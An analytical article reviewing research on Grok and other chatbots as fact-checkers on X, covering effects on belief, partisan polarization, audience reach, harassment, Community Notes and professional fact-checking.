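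*@Grok Is This True?* includes a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, meaning that the researchers recorded their plan before collecting data. Participants saw fact-checks written by language models, and some learned which model had written them. Their beliefs moved towards the verdicts and became more accurate, by about as much as in studies of professional fact-checking. The effects of professional fact-checking can be sizeable. Glauser describes an experiment with more than 14,000 Americans in which fact-checkers' warning labels reduced belief in false information by nearly 28%.

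Knowing that a fact-check came from Grok made Republican and Democratic participants respond to it differently, but knowing that it came from Perplexity did not. Rand reports that trust in Grok was also highly polarized, and describes a future of "different political tribes, different AI referees".

On X, every reply appears under Grok's name, so the results with the name shown are more relevant. Republicans use Grok more, so they are probably more receptive to its verdicts. If so, a correct verdict can leave both parties better informed but further apart. Suppose that 60% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans believe a false claim, and that Grok's verdict lowers belief by 4 points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans. The shares fall to 56% and 20%, so the gap grows from 30 points to 36. If the starting shares were reversed, the same drops would narrow the gap to 24 points. Researchers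 should therefore report accuracy and polarization separately.

In two experiments with 705 Americans, He and colleagues found much less partisan resistance. They built two chatbots on GPT 5.1, one that searched left-leaning outlets such as The Guardian and one that searched right-leaning outlets such as Breitbart. They also instructed each one to reflect its side's principles. Participants rated how much they trusted political headlines, questioned a chatbot about them and rated them again. Trust in true headlines rose and trust in false ones fell, even when the chatbot's politics differed from the participant's. This mismatch reduced the gain in trust only for true headlines that were also politically distant from the participant.

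Participants saw examples of the outlets that each of these chatbots used but had no earlier opinion of the chatbots, whereas many Americans already have an opinion of Grok. This may explain the difference. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* supports this explanation. In that experiment, people talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, and a short warning that the model was biased against their party made it 28% less persuasive. Grok's reputation could therefore make a correct answer less persuasive even when its owner had done nothing to influence that answer.

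Readers also follow wrong answers. In He and colleagues' experiments, trust shifted significantly when the chatbot mislabelled a headline or reached no conclusion. The size of the shifts may not carry over to X, because participants had to use the chatbot and rated the same headline immediately before and after, which can encourage people to change their rating. They also got answers of up to 300 words, usually with at least three sources, while many of Grok's public replies include no link.

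A chatbot may still persuade people better than a stranger does. *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation* reports an experiment with 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. Short corrections from other users slightly reduced belief in misinformation in Brazil and India, though the effect was often not statistically significant, and it was even smaller in the United Kingdom. Another experiment, described on the London School of Economics blog USAPP (2025), showed people fictional posts with randomly assigned types of fact-check. Its author suggests that AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement with misleading posts.

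### An older experiment with a worse result

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, found no overall benefit from AI fact-checks. They showed 2,159 Americans the same 40 political headlines, half of them true. One group saw only the headlines. The other groups also saw fact-checks by people, fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, or a button that revealed the ChatGPT fact-checks. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it.

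The researchers measured discernment, which for belief is:

discernment = share of true headlines believed − share of false headlines believed

| Fact-checks | Change in discernment, belief | Change in discernment, sharing |
|---|---|---|
| By people | +18.1 points | +9.0 points |
| By ChatGPT, always shown | −4.5 points | −0.4 points |
| By ChatGPT, behind a button | −0.3 points | −0.7 points |

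Only the changes from human fact-checks were statistically significant.

ChatGPT was good at spotting false headlines. It called 18 of the 20 false and was unsure about the other two. It did badly on the true ones, calling three true and four false, and expressing uncertainty about 13. When it wrongly called a true headline false, belief in the headline fell by 12.75 points. When it was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by 9.12 points. Together these two effects explain most of the 4.5-point fall in discernment:

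−12.75 × (4 ÷ 20) − 9.12 × (2 ÷ 20) ≈ −3.5 points

The human fact-checks worked mainly by confirming accurate news. They raised belief in true headlines by 15.6 points and hardly changed belief in false ones. ChatGPT 3.5 could confirm only three headlines, so it had little chance of producing the same benefit. Models with web search can confirm far more, and Grok now rates as true about half of the posts it judges. That is probably the main reason the newer experiments had better results, although their designs also differed. DeVerna and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other models or prompts. But wrong verdicts also did harm in He and colleagues' much newer experiments, so although better models make these mistakes less often, the mistakes can still mislead readers.

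The public seems to expect Grok to confirm many of the claims it is asked about. In September 2026 Wack and Warren had a survey company ask 1,000 American adults how often Grok says that a questioned claim is true. The median answer was in the 45% to 54% range, which includes the real figure.

In the group with the button, people who revealed ChatGPT's verdict were about 29 points more likely to believe false headlines that it had correctly called false than people who left the verdict hidden. People may check the headlines they already find plausible, so the labels may not have backfired. Any study of real users will face the same problem, because everyone who asks Grok about a post on X has chosen to ask. If askers believe more falsehoods than other users, that won't show that Grok misled them.

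### Who asks, and whose posts they question

According to Rand, Republicans were 59% more likely than Democrats to use Grok, while Democrats were only 16% more likely than Republicans to use Perplexity. Republicans were about twice as likely as Democrats to have their posts questioned, and users from both parties contributed to that difference.

It would be easy to imagine most requests as attacks on the other party, but these figures suggest otherwise. Take equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, and suppose that both groups question Republican posts twice as often as Democratic ones. For every 100 requests to Grok from Democrats there would be 159 from Republicans, divided roughly like this:

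| Who asks Grok | About a Republican's post | About a Democrat's post |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 41% of all requests | 20% |
| Democrats | 26% | 13% |

If both parties followed the assumed two-to-one ratio, Republicans questioning other Republicans would be the largest group, and slightly less than half of requests would cross party lines. The real shares depend on how far each party's habits differ from that ratio. A Republican who tags Grok under another Republican's post may be checking a claim before believing it or taking part in a quarrel within the party.

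Community Notes show a similar pattern. In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (2025), Renault, Mosleh and Rand found that the notes flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats, although Republicans were not meaningfully overrepresented among X users. Users may therefore question Republicans' posts more often because more of those posts are doubtful. Users may also see more posts by prominent Republicans, which can't be checked from the requests alone because they don't record the posts that users read but didn't ask about.

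### Small audiences and large totals

Bobek and colleagues found that Grok's median reply in spring 2025 came 2.68 minutes after the request and got 44 impressions, but no likes, reposts or replies. An impression means that X displayed the reply to someone, whether or not they read it. Most requests are replies inside existing threads, where casual readers rarely see them. The researchers conclude that Grok may work more as a private resource for the person who asks than as a public intervention.

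The total audience is much larger than the median suggests. If Grok answered 62% of the 7.1 million posts that Mei and colleagues counted in one week of August 2025, it wrote roughly 4.4 million replies. With a median of 20 views, half of those replies had at least 20 each:

4.4 million × ½ × 20 ≈ 44 million views

This figure is a minimum for one week's replies of every kind. If fact-checks draw typical audiences, they would account for more than nine million of the views.

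Neither calculation includes screenshots, because seeing a screenshot of a reply doesn't add to the reply's view count. People used Grok's wrong answers against the French lawmaker Aymeric Caron, and Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds* describes a similar attack on photographs posted by Gavin Newsom, the governor of California. These cases show that a wrong answer can spread widely, but not how often that happens or whether correct answers spread as widely. To find out, researchers could take a random sample of Grok's verdicts, grade them, and search X for pictures containing the same text.

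Grok usually answers before a Community Note is visible. In Bobek and colleagues' data, someone had called on Grok before the note appeared for 85.7% of the posts that got a displayed note. In Wack and Warren's newer sample of verification requests, the figure was 94.3%. Grok's reply is therefore often the first check that people in the thread see. The many more people who see only the original post may get no check until the note appears.

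### Fewer insults, perhaps

In Caramancion's comparison, most of the corrections that users wrote themselves drew personal attacks, and none of those made by invoking Grok did. The study covered five subjects: election denial, vaccines, climate change, immigration and crime, and claims that mass shootings were staged. The sample for each subject was ten corrections of each kind, chosen at random from those found in searches. A correction counted as attacked if at least one reply within 24 hours targeted the user personally, for example by insulting their intelligence. Criticism of the argument did not count.

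| Subject | Direct corrections attacked | Grok corrections attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Election denial | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Staged shootings | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Climate change | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Immigration and crime | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| All | 36 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The difference is far too large to be due to chance, even in a sample of this size. With 50 corrections of each type, the 95% confidence interval is about 58% to 84% for direct corrections and 0% to about 7% for those made through Grok. The bigger doubts are about what the study compared.

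The Grok group included people who had only asked whether a claim was true, which is less provocative than saying "you're wrong", with or without a chatbot. A better comparison would be between people who tag Grok when they ask "is this true?" and people who ask it without tagging Grok.

Corrections also needed at least one reply to enter the sample, and the published criteria don't rule out counting Grok's own answer as that reply. A request that no human answered could therefore have counted as a correction that drew no attacks. This may have happened often, since the median Grok reply got no response.

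Hostility may also have shifted to other targets. The study did not count insults aimed at Grok or at the original poster, and a public verdict against the poster could encourage people to insult them. The results are consistent with Grok protecting the person who makes the correction, but they don't show whether the thread as a whole became more polite.

### Whether a verdict ends the dispute

A chatbot's verdict can't settle an argument if people keep asking for new verdicts, as they did hundreds of times about the AI-generated airport video that DFRLab studied.

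The Quint followed a smaller dispute in India, over a post that compared schooling in the states of Uttar Pradesh and Tamil Nadu. A user asked Grok to check the post, and Grok replied that there was "no agenda, just numbers talking". The woman who wrote the post then used a screenshot of the exchange to defend herself. Someone else asked Perplexity, which also called the claim true. Another user changed the wording of the question and got a different answer, and a more detailed prompt produced a warning that the survey behind the numbers might not support a direct comparison. The later answers added useful context, but users got them only because they refused to accept the earlier ones.

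Cases like these show that a chatbot can prolong a dispute, but not that it usually does, because people rarely write articles about arguments that stopped. In Bobek and colleagues' data, at least half of Grok's replies got no response. The people involved may have accepted the answer, failed to see it, or continued arguing in another part of the thread.

Mei and colleagues cite experiments with other uses of AI that had mixed results. When Møller and colleagues put AI tools into a realistic social media environment, people posted more and were more engaged, but the conversations became worse and less authentic. In work by Tessler and colleagues, a model wrote statements that helped divided groups find common ground. Writing a statement that both sides accept is a different task from declaring one side right, so that success doesn't predict the effect of Grok's verdicts.

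By August 2026, 11.5% of the posts in Wack and Warren's original sample were no longer available, but the data don't show why. Some posters may have deleted a claim because Grok rejected it. Others may have closed their accounts or made them private, or X may have removed the post. The studies don't compare these posts with similar ones that nobody questioned, so it isn't clear whether 11.5% is high.

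Mei and colleagues tried to retrieve Grok's replies again after 48 hours and could not find 15% of them. Their spot checks suggested that the user had usually deleted the request too. Users may have done this because they disliked the verdict or because they had made a typing error.

Retracting a claim after it has been corrected can do little to repair the damage. CJR reports that Senator Ted Cruz's post about the Boston protest footage is now gone, but the accusation had already led to public claims that MSNBC was manipulating its viewers.

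Researchers could learn more from the requests that Grok fails to answer, which made up about 38% of the total in 2025. If Grok skips some requests for reasons unrelated to the post, such as a busy server, the unanswered ones form a natural comparison group:

effect on deletion = share deleted after an answered request − share deleted after an unanswered one

The same subtraction works for insults, the number of later replies and repeated requests. Researchers would need to check that the two groups of posts were similar beforehand, and to compare subscribers only with subscribers, because X now gives them priority when demand is high. They would also need about 7,500 posts in each group to detect a rise in deletions from 11.5% to 13%.

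### What happens to Community Notes

Indicator reports that Renault, Mosleh and Rand speculate chatbots may replace notes more than they complement them, which would help explain why Community Notes activity fell after Grok launched in threads. But the program already had other weaknesses that could easily make volunteers lose interest, even without chatbots. Almost 1.3 million people had enrolled by October 2025, yet only slightly more than 280,000 had ever written a note, and X never displayed about 90% of those notes.

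At the level of single posts, Bobek and colleagues found no sign that Grok affects notes. They used a regression, a statistical model that estimates how each feature of a post relates to its chance of getting a note when the other features stay the same. The coefficient for the number of Grok requests was −0.006. For a typical increase in requests (one standard deviation), the odds of a displayed note change by this factor:

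e<sup>−0.006</sup> ≈ 0.994

That is almost no change, and it could easily be due to chance. By comparison, a typical increase in the number of replies to the post multiplied the odds by about 4.5. Two features of the data may hide a real link. The researchers had only a random sample of Grok's replies, so a post with hundreds of requests might appear to have only one or two. Most requests are also replies themselves, so the estimated effect of the number of replies may include some of the effect of the requests.

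This result is consistent with the fall in activity across X, because the regression compares posts from a period when Grok was available under all of them. If a volunteer stops writing notes because Grok exists, every post loses that volunteer, however many requests it has.

Many volunteers were still writing notes in early 2026, and their notes appeared at about the same time as Grok's replies. On the posts with notes in Wack and Warren's sample, the median first note came half an hour after the first request to Grok. AI programs wrote some of those notes. Indicator reports that the AI programs' share of notes rated helpful grew from 11% in December 2025, which partly hid the decline in human contributions.

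It is still unclear whether Grok causes people to stop volunteering. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) suggests studying frequent and occasional contributors separately, and doing the same for contributors in different regions. X's newer limits on Grok, which allow only subscribers to get replies during certain hours, offer another test. If people use Grok as a substitute for notes, non-subscribers should request more notes during those hours.

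### What happens to fact-checkers' work

There is less evidence about the effects on professional fact-checkers. The best-documented effect is that they can use requests to Grok to see what people doubt. Indicator's tracker lets them find claims that many people are asking about, including true ones that deserve confirmation. It also shows Grok's median reply and any notes.

Many of the fears concern readers' habits. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute teaches people to leave a doubtful page and look for reliable sources elsewhere. He told Al Jazeera that he sees people doing the opposite with Grok, staying on X and asking a tool known for making things up. The studies of Grok's replies don't track what users do next, so they can't show whether people who ask Grok would otherwise have searched for evidence or believed the post.

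Another fear is that platforms will treat chatbots as a reason to stop paying for human fact-checking. Meta announced that it would end its partnerships with outside fact-checkers in January 2025, two months before users could tag Grok in threads. Grok can't have caused that decision, but it could make the decision harder to reverse.

If human checking shrank, chatbots would probably get worse too, because Grok uses Community Notes and the work of fact-checkers such as Factnameh as evidence. Cameron Martel, the marketing professor at Johns Hopkins, told Glauser that the systems have great promise when used together. A chatbot could refer breaking news and other claims it can't verify to human fact-checkers, and users could rate its answers. But Martel sees "no corporate will to invest heavily" in this kind of work.
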